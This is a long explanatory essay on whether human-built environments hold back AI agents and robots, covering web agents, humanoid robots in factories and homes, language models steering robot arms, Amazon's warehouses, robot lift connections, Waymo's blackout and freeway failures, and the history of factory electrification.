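An agent has even less control over a website, because most of the program runs on the owner's computers. But the agent can still learn which requests the page sends. In *WALT*, Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had agents explore copies of websites, turn functions such as search and comment into tools, and test them. On a classified-ads site, the tools raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 57.5 to 61.5 per cent. Tools based on the researchers' demonstrations raised it to 66.0 per cent. Prabhu and colleagues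 say CAPTCHAs and major site redesigns can make their method fail.

Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026) tried something similar on 94 live sites in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*. Their system, Unbrowse, records the internal requests a page makes and shares them with other agents. Looking up a fact took an average of 0.95 seconds with Unbrowse, compared with 3.4 seconds for a script that loaded the page in a browser. Learning a new site took 12.4 seconds on average, and Tham and colleagues estimate that an agent makes up this time after three to five uses.

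Tham works for the company behind Unbrowse, and the test favored Unbrowse because it included only reading tasks and left out sites that block all traffic from outside a browser. The typical speedup was 2.1 times on heavily protected sites, compared with 6.8 times on unprotected ones. Site owners can also change internal requests without notice, so Unbrowse retests its stored requests every six hours.

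Tham and colleagues acknowledge that using these requests without the site owner's agreement is a legal grey area, and their system did not yet check robots.txt. They propose paying owners who opt in, which might persuade a small publisher but probably not Amazon. Amazon already complains that agents skip its personalised recommendations, and an agent that makes the internal requests directly never loads the page that displays them.

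## Does a world built for human bodies hold robots back?

A software agent can sometimes write code to get round a program that is awkward to use, but a robot can't do that with a staircase. A step that is too high or a handle that its gripper can't turn may stop it, however well it plans. Owners can change their buildings, as many warehouse owners have done. Makers of humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs, want to fit the robot to the building instead.

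### The case for a human-shaped robot

Stairs, doorways, shelves and handles suit the size and reach of the human body. A robot with a similar body could in principle use all of them, as well as human tools, and a factory could put it at a workstation without moving anything. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues against this plan but quotes a defence of it by the head of the humanoid company Figure, who describes a choice between millions of specialised machines and "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks".

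The case looks stronger in homes, because few people would rebuild a flat to suit a robot. Figure argues that most research on adaptable robots takes place in settings that suit machines, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. A robot arm on a table works in a fixed space, and a wheeled robot needs open floor to turn. A bedroom may have only a narrow gap between the bed and the wall, so the robot has to step, lean and reach with its whole body.

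Human shape may also help with training. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes robots that learned from videos of people, with no robot demonstrations, to walk through cluttered homes on spoken command. A humanoid sees and moves more like a person than a wheeled machine with one arm does, so the human shape could be useful even in a building that a wheeled robot could enter.

Many of the people making this case sell humanoids or something that goes with them. Tesla's chief executive has said its humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Garg (2026), who works for a Siemens division that sells factory software, argues in *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* that humanoids can help modernise old factories without costly infrastructure upgrades. Brooks has an interest on the other side, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He says investors have asked him why he bothers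 making them if humanoids will soon take over.

If the wrong body shape were the main thing holding robots back, humanoids should do best at the jobs where other robots struggle. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that the human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work. Boston Dynamics' non-humanoid robot Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, though an employee has to bring it to the right place. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks varied goods at close to human speed in an area closed to people.

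### Humanoids at work in factories

According to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites an industry count of five million at work in 2025.

In 2025, BMW ran a ten-month pilot of Figure's humanoid, Figure 02, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW says the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. That averages one part every 50 seconds, but the hours may include time spent waiting for the production line, so the robot's speed could be higher. The 1,250 hours average only about 29 a week, or fewer per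 robot if several shared the work.

BMW's production network chief said the pilot had validated humanoids under real manufacturing conditions, eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Joins the Assembly Line in Europe* reports. The robot worked in an existing plant, though Salvador reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage. These changes were small compared with rebuilding a production line, but they weaken the claim that a humanoid can simply take a worker's place.

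A robot with human-like arms may be useful in a factory without walking, because the floor is mostly flat. For its next pilot, in Leipzig, BMW chose AEON, a robot that moves on wheels. BMW Group's *Le groupe BMW déploie pour la première fois des robots humanoïdes* describes its human-like body, which can carry different hands, grippers and scanning tools. BMW planned to use it from summer 2026 to assemble high-voltage batteries and make components. Koetsier (2026), in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, interviews the president of AEON's maker, Hexagon, about putting a thousand of the robots to work in one plant.

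Other companies report high success rates on narrow jobs. The Xiaomi figures come from *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift* (Maxam, 2026), and the garment figures come from *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026). Rivière and Denain describe the other two.

| Company | Task | Success claimed by the company | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
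| Xiaomi | Sorting parts in a car plant | 98%, up from 90.2% four months earlier | Robots completed a full eight-hour shift |
| CATL | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | At human speed, according to CATL |
| Aitu | Separating pieces of fabric for sewing | 97% | One product category and one type of fabric |
| Figure | Turning and moving parcels | 95% | One-hour demonstration, about four times slower than a worker |

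A success rate of 98 per cent can still leave a lot for people to do. If a robot handled one part every 50 seconds, BMW's average, it would fail about 12 times in an eight-hour shift. How much work that made for people would depend on whether the robot could try again by itself or someone had to free a jammed part. None of these percentages measures how often someone had to step in.

Robots are also slower than people. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports this for car plants, and Rivière and Denain put robots in general at 3 to 10 times slower. They don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But those hours only make up for the lower speed if the robot is at most two and a half times slower than a person who works eight. A robot that is four times slower does only five hours' worth of human work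 in 20 hours.

The factory results provide little evidence about how robots handle stairs or door handles, because the robots mostly stood at a workstation and repeated one job. They do show that humanoids can do some factory work with only modest changes to the plant, but not whether they can do it more cheaply than a wheeled robot or a fixed arm. BMW's choice for Leipzig suggests that a factory robot doesn't always need to walk.

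### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Homes are a better test of the humanoid case, since they vary much more and nobody has prepared them for a robot. In September 2026, Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robot, a Figure 03, had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. Figure had trained it to do these jobs elsewhere but had collected no data in the test homes, and the toys, towels and bedding used in the test were not part of that task training.

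To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Its speed varied by task. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one demonstration in which it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, and another in which it took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

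Figure also tested a version of the model that had the same training on the three jobs but had not first been trained on Index, the company's large collection of data on human behaviour. It succeeded in only 9 per cent of attempts. The robot's body and the kinds of home were the same, so the training on Index alone removed about half of the failures.

The remaining 44 per cent of attempts could have failed because of the software, the robot's hands or something about the homes, and the overall score doesn't separate these causes. Figure ran the test itself and chose the three tasks. Still, the result suggests that beds and sofas designed for people were not the main obstacle for the weaker version.

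Physical Intelligence tried unfamiliar homes before Figure did. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) presented a model for cleaning in new homes, and argued that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task in a new setting, rather than agility or dexterity. Rivière and Denain reached much the same conclusion in February 2026, calling the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck. They warn readers not to assume a robot has this ability unless the company has shown it. A factory can avoid the problem by keeping everything in the same place, but a family would not want to retrain its robot after buying a new duvet.

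### Letting a person steer

One way to find out what limits a robot is to let a person operate it remotely. The person sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with a controller, while the robot, the room and the task stay the same. If the person succeeds where the robot's own software fails, better software could do the task without changes to the robot's body or the room.

When a person controls a robot remotely, failure is harder to interpret than success. The cause could be the robot's body, the room or the remote connection. The operator may see a delayed or narrow picture and feel nothing through the controls. An operator who drops a cup might have held it easily with a better controller.

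Robot companies run part of this test whenever they collect training data. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes how people steer a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. Every successful recording shows that the robot's body can do that job in that place. A person can easily steer a robot through folding a towel, so if the network then fails to fold a similar towel in another house, the likely cause is its software.

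Some companies also sell remote help. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot. Salvador reports that NEO will come with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. 1X evidently expects the same robot in the same home to do more with a person's help. That fits the view that software is the limit, but the offer doesn't show how much more often NEO succeeds with help.

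Speed comparisons point the other way. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that its software handled parcels faster than the people who had demonstrated the job. Yet Rivière and Denain judged Figure's robot about four times slower than an ordinary worker in its hour-long parcel demonstration. If the demonstrators were steering the robot, as is common, they must have worked much more slowly than they would have by hand, and the robot's body or the remote controls would account for much of the lost speed. This is only a rough inference because the two comparisons come from different demonstrations.

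A proper comparison would have people and software control the same robot on the same tasks and report success, time and mistakes for both. It would also need to include tasks that are hard to do by remote control. Towels are soft, light and easy to see, so an operator can fold them with little sense of touch, but many other household and factory jobs depend on it.

### Matches, keys and numb fingertips

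Brooks, whose companies have built robots for several decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the humanoid plan will fail because of touch. He doubts that today's humanoids will ever learn to use their hands well. He accepts that they make economic sense if they can do whatever people do without any change to the workplace, but that requires human-level dexterity.

He illustrates the problem with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes about four times as long. She fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and fumbles when turning one the right way round. She can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles, so the difficulty comes from losing touch in her fingertips. A human hand has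 about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

Brooks then argues that machine learning has worked so well for speech and images because systems could learn from recordings, and engineers had already spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures so that people could understand them later. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. A video of someone lighting a match shows where the fingers move but leaves out most of what they feel. Collecting more such videos, as Figure and Tesla were doing in 2025, would therefore not supply the missing information.

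If Brooks is right, environments built for people hold robots back, because matchboxes and shirt buttons suit fingers that can feel. Giving humanoids the right number of fingers would not be enough to solve the problem. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He also predicts that companies will gradually give their "humanoids" wheels, simple grippers and extra eyes while keeping the name. AEON already has wheels, which fits part of that forecast.

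One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her abilities are very different from those needed in manual factory work or nursing. Another reader argued that a person who suddenly loses touch is a poor guide to a machine that has never had it, since the machine could learn to rely on other sensors. Brooks said he was criticizing the plan to learn dexterity from ordinary video alone, not the use of other sensors.

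Figure has since moved somewhat closer to Brooks's position. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, which feed directly into the model that controls its movements. VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* reports that the robot unscrewed bottle caps, took single pills out of an organiser and dispensed exact amounts from a syringe. Figure calls these results early, but they suggest that a humanoid can do some delicate jobs once it has touch. They count more against Brooks's prediction than against his argument about touch.

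Holson also proposed what he called a robot Olympics, with 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do. They include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52 per cent across the challenges they attempted. One robot put a key into a lock and turned it, which Holson had considered extremely hard without a sense of force. The robot was about five times slower than a person, and the company did not show it working on other locks.

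The tests in unfamiliar homes are the best evidence against the claim that learning from human behaviour won't work. Pre-training on Index raised Figure's success rate from 9 to 56 per cent, so a good deal of what the model learned from people did carry over to the robot. But tidying toys, making beds and folding towels need little force or fine touch. Holson had already singled out work with towels and T-shirts as needing only a hand that opens and closes, and as tolerating errors of one to three centimetres. The results therefore don't refute Brooks's claim about fine handwork, though they make his broader scepticism about learning from people look weaker.

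Brooks also objects to legs on safety grounds. A walking robot keeps its balance by putting a lot of energy into its motors, and if it falls, its metal limbs may hit someone hard. Doubling all of a robot's dimensions makes it about eight times heavier, and he estimates that it then needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. A reply that appears to come from Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, said that keeping robots in a separate area is normal in industry and that the company had a two-year plan for a robot that could safely leave that area. Legs let a humanoid climb stairs, but until it can walk safely near people, they also give owners a reason to put up barriers, which the human shape was supposed to make unnecessary.

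### A language model at the controls

In 2026, two studies tried a different approach to the software problem by turning the robot, or a simulated body, into something that a general-purpose agent could operate like a computer program. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this with robot arms. It gave ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, an interface based on one that people had used to steer robots remotely.

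The agent sees camera images and, in simulation, a three-dimensional view of the scene. A coloured virtual gripper appears over the scene, and the agent can move it without moving the real one. To open a drawer, the agent might click near the handle, turn the virtual gripper by 90 degrees, look at the new picture and shift the gripper a few centimetres. When the position looks right, the agent tells a simple controller to move the real gripper there. The agent then looks again and plans the next move.

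Agents handle dragging badly, so Hu and colleagues adapted some of the controls for them. For example, an agent can type an exact angle to rotate the virtual gripper.

Using the system, each model made ten attempts at each of six simulated tasks. These included turning on a stove, arranging seven blocks in rainbow order and building a T-shape that allowed an error of only about 8 millimetres. For comparison, the same models received the same pictures but had to send positions directly to the arm, with no virtual gripper for trying them out.

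| Model | Direct commands | With the VIA interface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 100.0% |

The interface greatly improved most models' scores but barely changed the best one's, much as program commands helped weak screen agents more than strong ones. Using a better model helped even more. Claude Fable 5 gained about 62 points from the interface, but without it, Astra scored 70 points higher than Fable. The arm, the objects and the table were the same throughout, so neither the robot's body nor the scene explains the weaker models' failures.

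This is close to a remote-operation test, with a stronger model in place of the person. Hu and colleagues don't report how well people did on the same tasks, so we can't tell how far the weaker models fell short of a human operator. But Astra's perfect score shows that the arm was capable of all six tasks.

Hu and colleagues then tried five tasks in a real room with a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper (unrelated to the box-unloading robot). The tasks were pulling a small chain to turn on a lamp, putting a toy in a drawer, folding a towel, wiping a mark off a table and opening a basket. Using Astra, the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, failing only when it grabbed the lamp's silver stem instead of its silver chain. When holding the wipe did not work in one attempt at cleaning the table, the robot dropped it and pushed it around with its closed gripper.

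With only 25 attempts, the true success rate could be little more than 80 per cent. Still, the robot opened drawers and handled objects designed for people, even though it had no legs, human-like hands or training for the tasks. It did all five tasks using cameras and distance sensors, without a sense of touch. None of the tasks is as delicate as picking up a match, and Hu and colleagues leave many-fingered hands to future work.

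The method is slow and fairly expensive. A successful simulated attempt averaged 51 interface calls and $3.20 with Astra, and $16.30 with Fable. Hu and colleagues allowed up to an hour for most tasks and two hours for the rainbow task. They say the system suits tasks where little moves while the model is thinking, such as careful assembly, but not catching a ball. Its simple controller can't yet plan a path around obstacles, which would matter in a crowded kitchen.

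### Four competitions without a physical robot

Aggarwal and Welleck took the idea further by entering one computer-use agent in four research competitions. They kept the agent's design the same and built a different program for each contest. In one, the agent walked through a three-dimensional building by pressing keys. In another, it found its way by typing questions to an AI guide. In the third, it marked the part of a scanned room, such as a drawer handle, that someone would touch to perform an action. In the fourth, it marked the objects in a video that matched a description.

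These contests also supplied the four kinds of task on which scores for the screen and text commands were within four points of each other. That comparison used separate practice tasks from each contest. Each row has its own scoring method, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Competition task | Place | Score using the screen | Score using text commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a building | 6th | 85.2 | 83.9 |
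| Finding a place by asking a guide | 3rd | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Marking the part of a room to touch | 1st | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Marking described objects in a video | 2nd | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The agent did better with the screen in two comparisons and better with text commands in two others, so a graphical interface did not hold it back much on these tasks. These results don't show whether a physical building would, because the agent never had to push open a heavy door or keep its balance on a step, and two of the comparisons didn't involve moving a body at all.

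The programs also did some of the difficult work. When the agent clicked an object in a video, a specialised model called SAM3 traced the object's outline and tracked it through the other frames. Other specialised models marked out objects in the scanned rooms. The results show that a general agent can use such tools well, but not that it could replace them. The problem also isn't solved, since the winning score for marking parts of a room was only 25.9 out of 100 on the main measure.

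Aggarwal and Welleck expect robots to follow the same path as computer-use agents, which once needed separate models to find buttons and now usually don't. As early evidence, they trained a general model with 9 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations of two gift-box tasks with a pair of simulated robot arms. The model output its movements as ordinary text and succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence designed for robots, succeeded in 59 per cent after training on the same demonstrations.

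The general model took about 400 milliseconds to write each action and received a new picture every second, which was fast enough for the arms. A humanoid has many more motors, and writing a position for each would take longer. Aggarwal and Welleck accept that such robots still need a more compact way to represent movement. Walking is even harder because, according to Brooks, a humanoid that starts to lose its balance has to recover within a few hundred milliseconds. The model could take that long to write a single action, so a faster controller would have to keep the robot upright.

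## Do robots do better when buildings and roads are changed for them?

Most of Amazon's warehouse robots can't climb a step or pick up a book, but they are useful because Amazon designed its warehouse floors so that they don't need to. Owners of hotels, roads and factories have also rebuilt them for machines, with less consistent results. The effect of the rebuilding is rarely easy to isolate, because the machines usually change at the same time.

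### Shelves that come to the worker

In an ordinary warehouse, a worker walks the aisles with a list of items to collect. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million, made robots that bring the shelves to the worker. A low robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the item. The robot finds its position by reading coded stickers on the floor, and a central program plans the routes. People stay outside the area where the robots drive, so the robots don't have to predict what people will do.

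The closed floor lets Amazon use a very simple robot. A later model, Hercules, carries 567 kilograms, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon's engineers halved the number of parts and cut the robot's height from about 30 to 20 centimetres, which left more room for stock. In 2017, Amazon put Hercules into six European sites within three months.

Deutsche Bank analysts estimated in 2016 that Kiva's robots had cut a warehouse's operating costs by about a fifth and the time to get an order ready from more than an hour to about 15 minutes. The drawback, besides the expense of the robots and the floor, is that people can't just walk in to pick up a dropped item. Amazon employees who must enter wear a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down or keep away.

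*Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Amazon has more than a million robots and 1.5 million workers. Most of the robots only move things. Scott Dresser, a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business, said in October 2026 that the company had only thousands of arms that can grasp products or parcels. That is less than one robot in a hundred, so people still do most of the picking.

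Part of the difficulty comes from the shelves, where each compartment holds a jumble of different products. This saves space and suits people, who can push a book aside to reach a bottle of shampoo. Amazon built its Vulcan arm, which can sense force, to do the same in the highest and lowest compartments. Workers need a ladder to reach the highest, which are about 2.4 metres up.

Between January and March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempted picks, or 90.9 per cent. Its software handed about 19.4 per cent of requests to people because it couldn't find a workable plan. If both figures describe the same stream of requests, the arm completed about 73 in every 100. The rest take up a worker's time, and a robot may also have to carry the whole set of shelves to another station, which adds to the traffic on the floor.

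Parcels are easier to grasp than loose products, but robot arms still drop some. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) reports that Amazon's Robin arm, which lifts parcels with eight suction cups, succeeded 93.73 per cent of the time with a learned model and 92.28 per cent with the best conventional method. The difference amounted to about 16,500 fewer failed grasps over more than a million operations.

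Amazon plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026. But by February 2026 it had stopped using Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms that it unveiled in October 2025, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

The new layout also changed the work people do. A study in the *ILR Review*, described in ifeng's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77 per cent more minor injuries linked to repetitive strain. Workers no longer walked miles or lifted as much, but they repeated the remaining movements faster. A union coalition had earlier reported higher injury rates in robotic warehouses. Amazon calls such findings flawed and outdated, and says its worldwide rate of recorded incidents has fallen 43 per cent since 2019.

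Amazon is also moving some robots out of the closed area. Its Proteus robot carries carts through spaces that people use. *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company upgraded it in June 2026 to follow instructions in ordinary language. The upgrade was part of a €10 billion investment in Amazon's European warehouses, according to *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Amazon can rebuild its warehouse floors for robots, but it evidently also sees value in robots that can work without a fence.

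### Pressing the button or calling the lift

A hotel delivery robot can roll along the corridors, but it needs the lift to reach another floor.

*Autonomous Operation of Novel Elevators for Robot Navigation* (Klingbeil, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) describes a Stanford robot with an arm that was taught to use unmodified lifts by finding and pressing buttons on panels it had never seen. Its software correctly located and labelled 86.2 per cent of the buttons in photographs from more than 60 lifts. In 14 live trials on three lifts, the robot found the right button every time and pressed it correctly 13 times.

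A return trip by lift takes four button presses, two to call the lift and two to choose a floor. If each press succeeded 13 times in 14 and the robot couldn't try again, it would complete about 74 per cent of its trips. Robot vision has improved greatly since 2010, and a robot can usually press again. But it still needs an arm, which a robot that only carries towels wouldn't otherwise need, and it has to tell which lift has arrived and whether the doors are about to close.

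A software connection lets a robot use a lift without pressing buttons on its panel. Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating robots in buildings, defines the messages that the robot and lift exchange. The lift reports its current floor, whether its doors are closed, moving or open, and whether it is serving people, serving robots or responding to a fire. The robot sends the floor it wants and an identifier for its journey, so that another robot can't redirect the lift halfway. After getting out, the robot sends a message to release the lift.

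Hotels had begun using this approach by 2014, when the robot company Savioke started a trial at an Aloft hotel in Cupertino, California. Its wheeled robot had a storage compartment but no arm, and it called the lift wirelessly. Even with this connection, a crowded lift may have no room for the robot, and guests have to wait if the robot reserves the lift for itself.

Older buildings are slow to convert because their lifts can be decades old, with controllers that may have no connection for outside software. The firm that maintains a lift is also responsible for its safety, so it has good reason to refuse an unfamiliar device. The installer has to add hardware, test that a robot's request can never override the fire controls, and get a wireless signal into a metal lift car inside a concrete shaft. A building with lifts from two makers may need this work done twice. Singapore published a technical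 reference in 2021 for exchanging data between robots, lifts and automatic doors, which should reduce the duplicated work in new buildings but doesn't help with old controllers.

Doors add to the cost because there are so many of them. Each needs a motor and a connection, and a fire door must still close in an emergency. How quickly the expense pays off depends on how often robots pass through. As a hypothetical example, if connecting a lift cost $20,000 and the connection lasted ten years, the expense would average $2,000 a year, spread over however many trips robots made.

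| Building | Robot trips per day | Cost of the connection per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | $0.05 |
| Hotel | 20 | $0.27 |
| Block of flats | 1 | $5.48 |

A hospital would probably be glad to pay for the connection, but residents of the flats would be better off meeting the robot in the lobby. A robot with an arm that can press buttons suits a delivery company whose customers live in many blocks, because the cost of the arm is spread over every building the robot visits.

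### Cars that learned the streets

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took a similar approach to roads. Its cars have cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and they obey the same lights and signs as human drivers. Waymo also makes detailed maps of a city before carrying passengers there, which give the cars extra information made for machines without requiring changes to the roads.

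Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It operates in 15 US cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In October 2026 it had roughly 4,000 cars and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

Streets designed for humans don't prevent a machine from driving well most of the time. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. These are the company's own comparisons, but they cover far more use than any of the robot trials in homes or factories.

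Learning to use ordinary streets has been expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, although Waymo isn't the division's only business. Waymo's cars also drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), an inefficiency that better roads wouldn't fix.

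### Roads that transmit

China has invested heavily in changing the roads as well as the cars. In 2024, five ministries selected 20 cities and groups of cities for a pilot of "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Cameras and other sensors at a junction detect nearby traffic, and a transmitter sends the information to cars that can receive it. A traffic light can also transmit its colour and the number of seconds until it changes.

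The main technical advantage is that a sensor on a pole can detect things hidden from a car's own sensors, however much computing power the car has. If a child steps out from behind a parked bus, the roadside equipment can warn an approaching car before the car's cameras have a clear view.

A 2024 Beijing tender budgeted about 9.9 billion yuan to equip 6,050 junctions with transmitters, a total that also covers networks and computing. That is around 1.6 million yuan ($230,000) per junction. Evidence of the benefit is harder to find than cost figures. A good test would compare journey times and near misses for the same cars at the same junctions with the transmitters on and off.

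Robotaxis in China still have to carry their own sensors, because a car may turn into a street with no transmitters, and even an equipped junction has cyclists and pedestrians who transmit nothing. A car that can handle streets without transmitters can usually handle equipped junctions too. Roadside equipment can still make the car safer, but it can't replace much of the car's own ability.

Much earlier, in 1999, the US communications regulator reserved a band of radio frequencies for messages between cars and roads. Few carmakers or road agencies used it, and in 2020 the regulator gave more than half of the band to Wi-Fi and similar uses. Neither group had much reason to install radios while the other had installed so few.

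### The night the lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go, a precaution from Waymo's early deployments. During the blackout, so many cars did this at once that the requests backed up, and the cars waited where they were.

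Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 of its cars entered that area between noon and 11 pm, so each stopped about twice on average. The company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty and handled only these cars, each would have had more than 11.

City staff couldn't easily get through to Waymo either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called its hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*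 (2026) reported that Waymo had told the state regulator in January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that under the industry's definitions, an automated car that can't continue should reach a "minimal risk condition", but that the standard sets no minimum for what counts as one. He has argued for years that the standard should set one.

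Connected traffic lights would have helped only if they had their own batteries, because the blackout would otherwise have shut off their transmitters too. Waymo instead began giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and request help less often. It also promised better emergency procedures. Both changes were quicker than rebuilding the city's signals, and Waymo could send the software to its whole fleet.

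Problems with freeway construction zones have proved harder to fix. In May 2026, Waymo stopped its freeway service after cars drove into construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had passed signs saying the ramps were closed. Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and began restoring freeway rides in late July.

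On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways until the company can show that they detect such hazards and respond properly. A new recall covers 4,488 cars after 11 entries into closed lanes, but Waymo has no final repair yet (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

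This failure is better evidence for changing the environment than the blackout is. Road crews mark closures with cones, signs and flashing lights for drivers to see, and the arrangement may change overnight. The US transport department supports a common data format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, in which road agencies can publish closures for navigation systems and automated cars. A reliable feed could keep a car away from a closed ramp before its sensors detected a cone. But the crew would have to update the feed whenever it moved the cones, and the car would still need to recognise closures that nobody had reported.

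### What electric motors did for factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electrification to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. People now often cite that history to argue for redesigning workplaces around a new machine instead of fitting the machine into the existing workplace.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, usually near the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and factories often had several floors to keep the shafts short. If one belt needed repair, a whole line of machines might stop.

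At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the building and the work much as before. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, stop one without stopping the others, and build lighter single-storey factories without heavy overhead shafts.

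Edison's generating station in New York opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920. By 1929 it was about 78 per cent, according to Warren Devine's history *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). David found that manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

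Owners had sensible reasons to wait those four decades. Their steam plants still worked and were already paid for, electricity was expensive at first, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories. Growing industries that needed new buildings anyway could adopt the new layout sooner. Lift connections should spread similarly, mostly when owners replace a lift or put up a new building.

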